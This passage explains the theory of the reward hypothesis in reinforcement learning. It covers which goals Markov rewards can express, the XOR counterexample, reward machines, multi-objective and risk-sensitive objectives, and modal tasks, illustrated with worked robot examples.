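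Pitis also allowed the discount to exceed 1 at some steps, as long as later rewards fade in the long run. Earlier work in economics by Meyer and by Epstein capped it at 1, assuming that every conceivable sequence of outcomes has a bounded utility. Pitis objected that many such sequences can never happen. A chess program, for example, doesn't need to assign a utility to playing the same opening move over and over.

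Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive a variable discount from a simpler condition, memorylessness, which requires that putting the same step in front of two gambles never changes which one the person prefers. This gives u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number. For example, a language course might be worth 1 in itself and double the value of any holiday that follows. Memorylessness allows this multiplier of 2, but Bowling and colleagues rule it out by capping γ(t) at 1. They show that their condition is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any positive number.

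Sutton's sentence mentions only a sum of rewards, with no multipliers. To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, under which improving one part of a run always improves the whole. Multipliers can violate this axiom. If a first step is worth 5 and multiplies a continuation worth 10 by 0, the total is 5. If the first step is worth only 4 but multiplies the same continuation by 1, the total is 14. A constant discount γ avoids this problem, because a designer can replace it with a plain sum in a task that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. If only the start and the final state matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics, the utility of a run simplifies further to the change in a single function of the state.

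Many agents train with entropy regularisation, which conflicts with independence because it adds a bonus for randomness to the objective. Suppose two actions each have a Q-value of 10. An agent that chooses between them at random might receive 10 plus a bonus of 0.7, while a coin toss imposed by the environment would be worth only 10. Under independence, both should be worth 10. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) applies independence only to chance events in the environment and uses separate axioms for the agent's own choices. Together, these axioms lead to exactly the standard bonus. One of the new axioms ties the probability of choosing an action to the value that would be lost by removing it, which Pitis acknowledges is a strong assumption.

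### The designer's goal and the agent's

Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals, which belong to the agent, from objective goals, which belong to its designer. With a subjective goal, the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. With an objective goal, the designer sends the agent a reward, as Alice does for Bob. The theorem applies to objective goals if the histories consist of Alice's observations instead of Bob's. For example, the owner of the can-collecting robot might hear colleagues complain about the noise and account for it in the reward, even if the robot has no microphone.

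An objective goal makes the fifth axiom easier to satisfy, because Alice can enlarge her state description. To express the traveller's goal, she could keep track of the best moment so far and reward Bob whenever a moment beats it. But Bob may not see her notes, in which case he would receive 3 for a moment on one trip and nothing for the same moment on another. Unless he remembered his earlier rewards, he could not tell when to take the certain 4 and when to toss the coin. The reward would express Alice's goal correctly, but Bob would lack the information to pursue it well.

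Variable discounts raise another difficulty because the hypothesis refers to a single signal, while the theorem gives two numbers for each step, r and γ. Bowling and colleagues have Alice apply the discounts before she sends the reward, so that Bob only has to add. If three identical steps each have a reward of 8 and a discount of ½, Bob receives 8, 4 and 2. He gets one number per step, but it depends on earlier steps as well as the current one, so it isn't a Markov reward for him unless his state includes the accumulated discount. Alice could instead send γ separately, as Bowling and colleagues mention, but Bob would then receive two signals rather than the one in Sutton's hypothesis.

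### People who break the axioms

Psychologists, notably Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have shown that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so human goals may violate them too. The discounted sum also describes people's choices poorly. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, who concluded that it "has little empirical support".

Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. Pitis likewise attributes the violations to the limits of human reasoning. This is a good answer when the person has made a mistake, as when a chess player who wants to win blunders away a queen.

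The answer is weaker when it isn't clear which choice is the mistake. Bowling and colleagues describe somebody who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but on day 100 takes the $100 instead of waiting another day for the $110. If the value of money is proportional to the amount and the daily discount factor γ is constant, the first choice requires 1.1γ to be greater than 1 and the second requires it to be less than 1. A designer writing down this person's goal would have to decide which choice reflects it.

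Bowling and colleagues find it hard to reject the principle that such a person violates, which is that the ranking of two continuations shouldn't change merely because the events leading up to them have gone from possible to certain. Independence implies this principle, but somebody who rejects independence could still accept it. The principle gives a reason to think that one of the two choices is wrong, but doesn't show which. The theorem doesn't depend on whether either choice is wrong, because it covers only goals that a person can express in line with the axioms. The argument assumes that all human goals are of that kind, and psychological evidence about choices cannot settle whether they are.

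### Reward as syntax, preference as meaning

Another way to understand what the theorem connects is to treat reward as syntax, as Abel and Ho do. In linguistics, syntax is the form of an expression and semantics is its meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but describe the same event. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. The whole reward function, together with a rule for combining rewards over time and across chance events, produces a ranking of policies, and that ranking gives the reward its meaning.

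In the theorem, the reward is unique only up to multiplication by a positive constant. For example, doubling the can-collecting robot's rewards from 1.9 and −3 to 3.8 and −6 changes every number in the table but not the ranking of policies, so both reward functions express the same goal.

On this view, the reward hypothesis is a claim about how much one language can express. Abel and Ho compare Markov reward with other languages, including logical formulas about what must happen over time and programs that generate rewards, and rate several of them as more expressive. Markov reward has a practical advantage in dynamic programming, a family of methods that compute the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Strictly ordered priorities, like those of the robot's owner, are more expressive but lack this advantage.

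A language for goals should also let people combine them. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that has learned one route to a big cheese and a small blue one, and another to the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might take the rat straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals and then plan a new route. This is a reason to represent goals separately from behaviour even when the environment never changes.

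Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should start from rewards or from preferences. Reinforcement learning has mostly started from rewards, which are convenient for computation. A theory that started from preferences would have to deal with how long and complicated a goal's description can be, which Abel and Ho say researchers have somewhat neglected. The Markov reward theorem guarantees a suitable reward function when the axioms hold, but that function could need a separate number for every possible step.

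## Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The Markov reward theorem starts from a person's preferences, whereas Abel and colleagues start from an environment with fixed states, transition probabilities and discount factor. They define a task in that environment and ask whether any Markov reward can express it, but find that some very simple tasks have no such reward.

### Acceptable policies and rankings

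Abel and colleagues let Alice define a task in three ways. One is to list the deterministic policies that she would accept from Bob. A reward expresses this list if all the acceptable policies have the same expected return from the start state and every other policy has a lower one. A looser test lets the acceptable policies have different returns, as long as each has a higher return than every policy that isn't on the list.

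Alice can also rank policies, for instance by marking some as excellent, some as good and some as dangerous, and leaving out the rest. The policies' returns must then agree with every comparison she has made. She can instead rank individual runs of a fixed length (trajectories), and their discounted sums of rewards must then agree with her ranking. This ranking can express an instruction to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

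The main theorem is that each of these ways of defining a task allows tasks that no Markov reward can express. One small example is enough to prove it.

### The XOR task

Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, starting in the kitchen. On each visit, it fills an urn with either tea or coffee. Its owner wants tea in one room and coffee in the other, but doesn't mind which room gets which. The choice of drink doesn't affect where the robot goes next, and the state records only which room the robot is in. This is a version of the XOR task, named after the logical operation "exclusive or".

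Let 1 stand for tea and 2 for coffee, and let V₁₂ be the return of the policy that serves tea in the kitchen and coffee in the hall. The robot is in the kitchen on the first, third and fifth steps and so on, so the kitchen reward has a total weight of k = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … over the whole run. The hall reward has a total weight of h = γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …. The four returns are:

- V₁₂ = k × r(kitchen, tea) + h × r(hall, coffee)
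- V₂₁ = k × r(kitchen, coffee) + h × r(hall, tea)
- V₁₁ = k × r(kitchen, tea) + h × r(hall, tea)
- V₂₂ = k × r(kitchen, coffee) + h × r(hall, coffee)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two. So, whatever the rewards are,

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

If both wanted policies beat both unwanted ones, the left side would be larger than the right. Therefore, no Markov reward can express the owner's task. The same proof covers rankings of policies, because the owner's list is a ranking with two levels. It also covers rankings of two-step runs, with k = 1 and h = γ.

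With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for tea in the kitchen, 1 for coffee in the hall and 0 otherwise fails to express the robot's task.

| Kitchen | Hall | Wanted? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | coffee | yes | 10 |
| coffee | tea | yes | 0 |
| tea | tea | no | 5.26 |
| coffee | coffee | no | 4.74 |

The returns in each pair add up to 10. Raising the second wanted policy's return would either lower the first one's or raise the returns of the unwanted policies.

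The equation can fail if the choice of drink affects where the robot goes, but Abel and colleagues prove that the task still has no Markov reward, whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor. A standard result about policy improvement explains why. If a policy isn't optimal from every state, changing its action in one well-chosen state gives a policy that is at least as good from every state. But changing one drink in a wanted policy always gives an unwanted policy, which must be worse. So a reward that expressed the task would have to make both wanted policies optimal from every state. Both drinks would then be optimal in both rooms, so the unwanted policies would be optimal too.

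Some similar tasks pass the looser test. Suppose the owner accepts anything except coffee in both rooms. No reward can give the three acceptable policies equal returns and the fourth a lower one, because the equation implies that if three of the returns are equal, the fourth is too. But a reward of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee gives the acceptable policies returns of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the unacceptable one 0.

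### A state the agent never reaches

Abel and colleagues' other counterexample is easier to dismiss. Suppose the door between the kitchen and the hall is locked, so the robot stays in the kitchen forever. The owner accepts only one policy, which is to serve coffee in the kitchen and tea in the hall. A robot whose policy is to serve coffee in both rooms would behave the same way. The two policies have the same return under every reward, so no reward makes only the first one optimal.

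This is consistent with the earlier result that, for any deterministic policy, some reward makes it the only optimal one. That result is based on returns from every state, including the hall, while Abel and colleagues compare returns only from the start. No Markov reward can express the XOR task on either basis.

Bowling and colleagues call this the steady-state case and reply that it ranks one policy above another even though both produce identical outcomes. On their definition, a goal is a preference about outcomes, so the owner has no goal that separates the two policies. This seems right if the door will certainly stay locked. But an owner who cares what the robot would do in the hall probably thinks somebody might unlock the door. In that case, the environment should include a small chance that the door opens, and a reward can separate the policies.

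The XOR task doesn't have this weakness, because serving two drinks and serving one are visibly different outcomes. Bowling and colleagues instead exclude it with their γ-indifference axiom, because the better drink for the hall depends on what the robot served in the kitchen.

### Optimal actions combine freely

No Markov reward can express the XOR task. Skalse and Abate proved that, for any Markov reward, each state has a set of permitted actions, and the optimal policies are all those that choose only from these sets. This is because all optimal policies share the same Q-values, and an action is optimal in a state if it has the highest Q-value there. So if one optimal policy chooses tea in the hall, tea is optimal there regardless of which optimal actions the agent takes elsewhere.

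For this reason, no Markov reward can express the task "always go in the same direction", as both papers point out. On a grid of nine squares, the designer wants four policies to be optimal: always up, always down, always left and always right. A Markov reward that makes all four optimal also makes every direction optimal in every square, so all 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies are optimal.

The same limit prevents an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors from being the only optimal policy. A designer usually wants the mixture because an opponent could work out a predictable policy and exploit it. The transition probabilities of a Markov decision process don't change in response to the agent's policy, so the mixture can't do better than the best fixed choice.

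### Finding a reward if there is one

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or show that none exists. They work because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often, and how soon, the policy takes each action in each state. For the tea and coffee robot, the weights are k and h. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, can find rewards that satisfy them all or show that none exist.

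Given a list of acceptable policies, the algorithm checks only the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. These checks are enough because improving any other unacceptable policy one state at a time can lead to an optimal policy, and must pass through a checked policy on the way. With 20 states and 3 actions, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but only 40 of them differ from any given acceptable policy in a single state.

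The algorithms run in polynomial time, so their running time grows as a power of the problem's size, not exponentially. That size includes Alice's description of the task, so if she ranks all 3.5 billion policies, the algorithm has to read the whole ranking. The result also requires rewards that can take any value. If Alice may use only a fixed set of values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for any such problem.

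Alice can look for a single reward that works in several environments by combining their inequalities, but she may not find one even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own. In Abel and colleagues' example, the task is to take action 1 in state A and action 2 in state B. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so the task amounts to staying in A. In the other environment, the actions have the opposite effects, so the task amounts to staying in B. No reward that depends only on the state can favour both. The example depends on that restriction, because a reward of 0 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they don't give one.

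### How often random tasks fail

Abel and colleagues tested whether inexpressible tasks are rare by running their algorithm on randomly generated lists of acceptable policies. The standard environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, and the standard list contained two policies. They then varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the length of the list and how much its policies differed. Each data point used 200 random lists.

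In nearly every setting, some lists had no Markov reward. More lists passed the looser test than the strict one. Longer lists failed more often, as did lists whose policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

Failures among random lists are unsurprising. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies. If just two of them are optimal, they must differ in exactly one state. Only 8 of the other 80 policies differ from any given policy in this way, so at most one random pair in ten can pass. People don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random, so the experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are common among all possible tasks, but not whether they are common among the tasks people want.

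Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that the algorithm had designed. They used the textbook grid world with a goal and a fire, in which the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious: next to the fire, the agent steered in a safe direction and relied on a slip to carry it onwards. They trained agents with Q-learning, a method that estimates Q-values from experience, for 250 episodes of ten steps, and repeated this 50 times. Some agents received the designed reward, and others the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

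The agents quickly learned an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the usual reward, they learned more slowly and ended up slightly further from the acceptable policies on average. Abel and colleagues measured success by closeness to the two cautious policies that the algorithm had used to build the designed reward, so these results don't show that that reward is better in general. The usual reward favours a different way of reaching the goal.

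### Adding memory to the state

The standard reply to the XOR task is that the state leaves out relevant information. If the robot's state in the hall also records which drink it last served in the kitchen, the owner can give it a reward of 1 for serving the other drink in the hall and 0 for everything else. This reward is Markov in the enlarged state and makes both wanted policies optimal. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others resolves the XOR task with a procedure for constructing new states.

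Sutton's statement of the hypothesis doesn't include the Markov restriction, so the counterexamples refute only the stronger claim that a Markov reward exists for whatever state description the designer has. But enlarging the state also creates new policies. With the larger state, the tea and coffee robot can choose a drink at random on each visit to the kitchen and serve the other one in the hall, which earns the same reward. An owner who wants each room to get the same drink on every visit would have to add more memory to the state.

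Making the reward depend on the entire history would always supply enough memory, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. With four states and three actions, each step has 12 possibilities, so there are about 62 billion possible histories of ten steps. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the reward machine, which stores only the information the task needs. It has a small set of internal states, moves between them when certain events happen, and outputs a reward with each move.

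Take a robot that has to fetch coffee and then deliver it to a desk. If its state is only its position, arriving at the desk looks the same with or without coffee, and no Markov reward can tell the two arrivals apart. The robot's policy has the same problem. In a corridor with the desk at one end and the coffee at the other, the robot has to go one way before it has coffee and the opposite way afterwards. A reward machine with two working states solves both problems:

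| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | reaches the coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| no coffee | reaches the desk | no coffee | 0 |
| has coffee | reaches the desk | task over | 1 |

The robot treats its position and the machine state together as its state. The reward is then Markov, and ordinary learning methods apply.

Adding memory to the state increases the number of states. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses an example office with 15 × 11 = 165 squares. A robot has to visit one inner office, then another, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. It has to remember which of three stages it has reached, which gives 495 combinations of square and stage. Tasks with many independent parts need far more. A robot that had to collect ten objects in any order would need to remember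 which of them it already had. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 machine states, or 168,960 combinations in the same office.

Learning doesn't have to slow down in proportion. The usual method keeps a separate table of Q-values for each machine state. It can update all the tables after every step because the machine determines what reward that step would have earned in any other machine state. Krug and Neider prove that their version converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning.

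### Where the memory comes from

An ordinary reward machine also needs a labelling function, which is code that translates the environment's raw state into events such as "reached the desk". Krug and Neider consider this a serious burden because a user has to write one for every environment and task. Their symbolic reward machines instead use formulas that are evaluated directly on the raw state, for example to test whether a coordinate lies within a certain range.

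They also describe an algorithm that learns the machine, starting from one with a single state. Whenever the environment gives a different reward from the one the machine predicts, the algorithm stores that run and builds a new machine that fits all the stored runs. In their tests, the new methods did better than ordinary reinforcement learning and as well as existing reward machine methods.

Learning a reward machine is harder if the rewards are noisy. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an agent has to find equipment, mine gold or platinum, and sell it at a market where prices vary. An algorithm designed for exact rewards treats each new price as evidence of a new stage in the task, so it either finds no machine that fits or produces a very large one. Corazza and colleagues let each transition of the machine output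 a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number, and their algorithm outperformed earlier ones in two case studies. They also prove that machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policy, so the algorithm only has to estimate the averages correctly. It requires a bound on the noise in advance, and it can fail if noise hides the difference between two rewards.

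Some tasks need more memory than any finite machine has. Suppose a robot may go any distance north and must then come back the same distance south. A reward machine needs a different state for each distance, so without an upper limit it needs infinitely many. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language designed for checking software while it runs. The language can store the distance as a variable and compare it later, so the task is short to write down. But the number of combined states can still be infinite, and the agent has to learn what to do in them.

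Their experiments also show why the agent needs access to the memory. In an earlier system, the agent couldn't see the monitor's state, so the same action in the same place could earn different rewards for no reason the agent could detect. Bob had the same problem when he couldn't see Alice's notes on the best moment so far. When Donnelly and colleagues showed the agent the monitor's state, it learned tasks that depend on history more effectively.

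Another approach keeps the reward and the state the same but changes how it combines the rewards. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the discounted sum with other summaries, such as the largest reward, the smallest reward or the average. An algorithm must be able to compute the summary one reward at a time. The discounted maximum, for example, is the larger of the first reward and γ times the discounted maximum of the rest. An average requires a running count and total. Tang and colleagues adapted standard learning algorithms to these summaries and applied them to several tasks, including choosing an investment portfolio with a high return relative to its variability.

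This avoids redesigning the reward, but it gives up the "cumulative sum" in Sutton's hypothesis. Keeping the state fixed can also rule out the best policy, because the best choice for a goal like the traveller's depends on the best moment so far, which a policy based only on the current situation cannot take into account.

### Comparing ways to specify a task

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying a task, including Markov rewards and reward machines. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Subramani and colleagues settled this for all 17 × 17 = 289 ordered pairs. Four of the best-known formalisms have quite different limits:

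| Formalism | How it scores a policy | Example of what it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | expected discounted sum of rewards | the XOR task |
| Reward machine | the same, with rewards that depend on the machine's state | a ranking that changes abruptly after a tiny change in the policy |
| Limit average reward | average reward per step in the long run | a preference about the first few steps only |
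| Linear temporal logic | probability that a logical statement about the run is true | a strict ranking of three deterministic policies in an environment without chance |

The abrupt change in the second row can arise from a reasonable goal, such as that a robot must never enter a fire. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of entering the fire at every step, it will almost certainly do so eventually, so its probability of success over an endless run is 0. If the chance is exactly zero, the probability of success is 1. Temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", captures this difference. A discounted reward gives the two policies almost the same value, because discounting makes a fire in the distant future count for very little.

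Other formalisms change how policies are scored. One applies a function to the expected return, and it can express the XOR task. In the example with tea and coffee, the wanted policies have returns of 10 and 0, and the unwanted ones have 5.26 and 4.74. If the score is the squared distance from 5, the wanted policies both get 25 and the unwanted ones about 0.07. Another adds a term that depends on the agent's action probabilities. If rock, paper and scissors all earn the same reward and the extra term is a bonus for randomness, playing each with equal probability becomes the only optimal policy. Neither score is an expected sum of rewards that depend only on what happens, so neither example supports the reward hypothesis as Sutton stated it.

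Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines, limit averages, temporal logic, functions of the expected return and bonuses for randomness can each express a task that the other four cannot. A direct ranking of all policies can express every task, even the steady-state one, but somebody would have to write out the ranking. The researchers suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is practical to optimise in general, although they didn't study this. The comparison assumes a constant discount factor and policies that depend only on the environment's current state. A robot with a reward machine would normally see the machine's state too.

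These limits also affect systems that learn a reward from human judgements, since most such systems assume that the reward is Markov. If the owner of the tea and coffee robot compared pairs of policies, the system would look for the Markov reward that best fitted the answers. Every Markov reward satisfies V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂, so the system would get at least one comparison wrong, however many answers the owner gave.

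## Several objectives, limits on risk, and values that cannot be compared

Skalse and Abate study more realistic goals than the tea and coffee task, such as balancing two objectives, avoiding gambles and staying able to return to an earlier state. They prove that Markov rewards can express almost none of these either.

### The weighted-sum theorem

Suppose the can-collecting robot serves two floors of an office, and its owner counts the cans from each floor separately. Every policy then has two expected returns. A multi-objective goal is a rule that turns these returns into a ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward produces the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too:

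R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂

The weights are fixed numbers, and the theorem holds for any finite number of objectives. The proof, like Abel and colleagues' algorithms, uses the fact that a policy's return is linear in how often and how soon it takes each action. The goal depends only on the two floors' returns, so policies that have the same return on both floors must rank equally. A linear quantity that changes only when one of the floors' returns changes must be a weighted sum of those returns. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group's members.

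Suppose the robot has three policies, and we write the cans it collects each day as (upstairs, downstairs). Working only upstairs gives (10, 0), and working only downstairs gives (0, 10). Serving both floors gives (4, 4), because the robot loses time in the lift. The owner likes (4, 4) best, but no non-negative weights rank it above the other two. The three policies are worth 10w₁, 10w₂ and 4w₁ + 4w₂. The larger of 10w₁ and 10w₂ is at least their average, 5w₁ + 5w₂, which is more than 4w₁ + 4w₂ unless both weights are zero. Weights of −1 would put the balanced policy first, with −8 against −10 and −10, but they penalise the robot for every can it collects, so a robot that never left its dock would score higher still.

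The robot could also toss a coin each morning to choose a floor, which brings in (5, 5) on average. No weights make this policy strictly better than all others. With equal weights, it ties with working only upstairs, and with unequal weights, always working on one of the floors is better.

Whether the coin toss is better than (4, 4) depends on what the owner means by balance. An owner who compares the floors' long-run averages prefers the coin toss, because the worse-served floor averages 5 cans a day instead of 4. An owner who judges each day separately prefers (4, 4), because each day's coin toss leaves one floor with nothing.

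A reward function can express the goal of the owner who judges each day, but only if the state includes the day's count for each floor. The robot then earns a reward of 1 each time the lower count rises. With counts of 3 and 1, a can from the floor with 1 earns the reward, and a can from the other floor earns nothing. By evening, the rewards add up to the lower count. Extra memory doesn't help with the owner who compares averages. This owner considers working only upstairs and working only downstairs equally bad, but prefers a gamble between them to either one. The independence axiom rules out this preference, however much information the state includes.

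### Priorities, guarantees and thresholds

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four common kinds of goal. In each case, a single Markov reward is enough only when the goal is barely multi-objective.

| Goal | How it ranks policies | When one Markov reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | by one objective, with another to break ties | the objectives rank policies identically, in exact reverse or not at all |
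| Worst case | by whichever objective has the lowest return | the same objective is always the lowest |
| Thresholds | by how many objectives reach their targets | for each target, all policies reach it or none do |
| Constraint | by one objective, once another reaches its target | the objectives rank policies identically, or all policies reach the target, or none do |

These results are about ranking all policies. Getting only the best policy right is easier, and a reward can do it even for the owner who puts the battery before any number of cans. Let p be the probability that a search on a low battery runs it flat, and P the penalty for a rescue. If the robot otherwise docks when low, searching on a low battery is worth (1 − p) × 10 + p × (9 − P), and docking is worth 9. Docking is therefore better whenever P is above 1/p − 1. The penalty must exceed 1 in the original office, where p is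 ½, and 9 in the smaller office, where p is one in ten. If p were one in a thousand, it would have to exceed 999. No single penalty works in every office, although a large enough one exists for each.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. They look for a way to state such priorities without knowing the environment, and keep all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except continuity. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that each outcome then has a list of numbers instead of a single utility. The first number on which two lists differ determines which outcome is preferred, as with letters in dictionary order.

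Hausner's theorem does not specify the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough if there is one kind of disaster and any chance of it is worse than any safe gamble. The first number is the probability of staying safe. The second is the expected reward, which matters only when the options are equally likely to stay safe. Each step's reward is multiplied by the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so a reward of 2 before a 10% risk of disaster adds 1.8.

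They also prove that finite problems with lists of rewards still have a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. This familiar property of Markov rewards therefore doesn't rely on continuity. However, the proof assumes that every number in the list has a discount below 1. The probability of staying safe has no discount, so the proof doesn't directly cover the two-number case.

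Under strict priority, if one route is safer than another by even one chance in a billion, the robot must take it, however many cans it gives up. When risks almost always differ slightly, the number of cans almost never affects the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues recommend such objectives only where people would refuse any trade-off, and suspect that these cases are uncommon.

### A constraint on the average

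Constraints are harder to handle than priorities because they violate independence as well as continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with an agent that chooses between two actions twice. In a version with simple numbers, a robot makes two deliveries, each either quick or slow. A quick delivery earns 5 and uses one unit of charge, while a slow one earns nothing and gains one unit. The owner wants the highest average earnings, as long as the robot doesn't lose charge on average.

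| Deliveries | Earnings | Change in charge | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| two quick | 10 | −2 | no |
| one quick, one slow | 5 | 0 | yes |
| two slow | 0 | +2 | yes |

The owner prefers one quick and one slow delivery to two quick deliveries, because two quick deliveries break the constraint. If each option is mixed with an equal chance of two slow deliveries, the first mixture earns 2.5 on average and the second earns 5. The constraint allows the second mixture because its average change in charge is 0. The owner therefore prefers the second mixture, and this reversal violates independence.

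Continuity fails too, because no gamble between the best option (one quick and one slow delivery) and the worst (two quick) is exactly as good as two slow deliveries. The gamble is worse than two slow deliveries if it has any chance of two quick ones, because it then loses charge on average, and better if it has none.

A robot that made only one delivery would have to toss a coin between quick and slow, earning 2.5 on average with no average loss of charge. If each unit of charge were worth 2.5 in the reward, the two deliveries would have the same total reward. The coin toss would then be optimal, but so would always choosing the quick delivery, which breaks the constraint.

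The reversal happens because, in the average, a run with charge to spare offsets one that ends with a dead battery. Many owners who ask for a constraint would not accept this. They want a limit on every run, which is closer to strict priority.

### Gambles that depend on the past

Skalse and Abate give the example of a cautious person who prefers a certain reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11 and otherwise nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the gamble, because its expected reward is 5.5. Economists usually model caution by applying a concave function to the reward, so that each extra unit adds less value than the one before. With the square root, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble only 1.66.

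If the whole return comes as a single reward, a designer can replace that reward with its square root. This fails when rewards accumulate. Two rewards of 4 total 8, whose square root is 2.83, but their separate square roots add up to 4. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards put all runs in the same order, the return under one must equal the return under the other times a positive number, plus a constant, which rules out any concave function that curves.

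The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment can't produce. In an environment that branches like a tree, each state can be reached by only one path, so a suitable reward can exist. The designer would need to know the environment in detail to write that reward, and it might lead to different behaviour in other environments.

A cautious agent's best choice, like the traveller's, depends on what it already has. If it has nothing, the certain 5 is better. If it has already collected 100, the certain 5 gives √105 ≈ 10.25, while the gamble gives the average of √111 and √100, which is about 10.27, so the gamble is better.

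Remembering one extra number is enough to get both choices right. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a "stock" to the state, which records the reward so far. Without discounting, the new reward for each step is f(new total) − f(old total), where f is the function the designer cares about. If f is the square root, a payment of 5 gives a new reward of 2.24 when the old total is zero, but only 0.25 when it is 100. The new rewards add up to the square root of the final total.

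Discounting narrows the choice of f. There must be a number α between 0 and 1 for which

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

for every c. The square root passes, with α = √γ, but the exponential functions that economists often use for caution don't. For discounted tasks with no time limit, the proof also requires f to have a limited slope, which excludes the square root because it is infinitely steep at zero. Minimising the distance from a target total passes both tests. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent on the video game Pong that could finish with various chosen scores. They told it which score to aim for by setting its initial stock.

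Other cautious goals can't be written as the average of a function of the return. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1, with a penalty for variance. If the score is the average total minus four times the variance, always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2 and a score of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the random reward always gives a total of 1 and so a score of 1, which means the best policy has to remember that reward.

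Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom and fix it by enlarging the state. That makes the right policy optimal, but the full ranking still violates independence. A guaranteed 1 ranks above a guaranteed 0. If each is mixed with an equal chance of 0, the first becomes a coin toss that scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the second still scores 0, so the order reverses. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward can reproduce a ranking of this kind, even with the stock in the state.

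There are ways around this for some goals. To maximise the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, a designer can try a series of targets, train the agent to minimise its average shortfall from each one, and pick the target that gives the best result. No reward works if the goal treats any chance of a negative return, however small, as equally unacceptable. But Ávila Pires and colleagues show that a method which tracks the whole distribution of returns can still find the best policy in tasks of limited length.

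In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues use the Allais paradox to argue that independence excludes some attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second decision differs from the first only in that both options replace an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing. Independence therefore requires the same choice each time, and a concave function of money can't explain the switch.

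### What the agent could have done

The instruction "You should always be able to return to the start" requires a robot to keep a route back open, but not to take it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens.

In one known building, an ordinary reward can express this instruction. The designer lists every room from which the robot can't get back and penalizes entering any of them. But the list would be wrong in a building whose doors lock differently. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable Markov reward in each particular environment, but that none has a reward that works in all environments, unless the modal part makes no difference to the ranking. This weakens the argument that rewards, unlike lists of actions, carry over to new environments.

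The instruction also doesn't fit Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal as a ranking of histories. Two robots in different buildings could see and do the same things, though the door behind one is unlocked and the door behind the other is locked. Their histories would be identical, but only one robot would have obeyed. A designer who had the floor plans could tell the cases apart and send different rewards. In this case the reward must depend on information about the environment, which a longer memory of the run may not supply.

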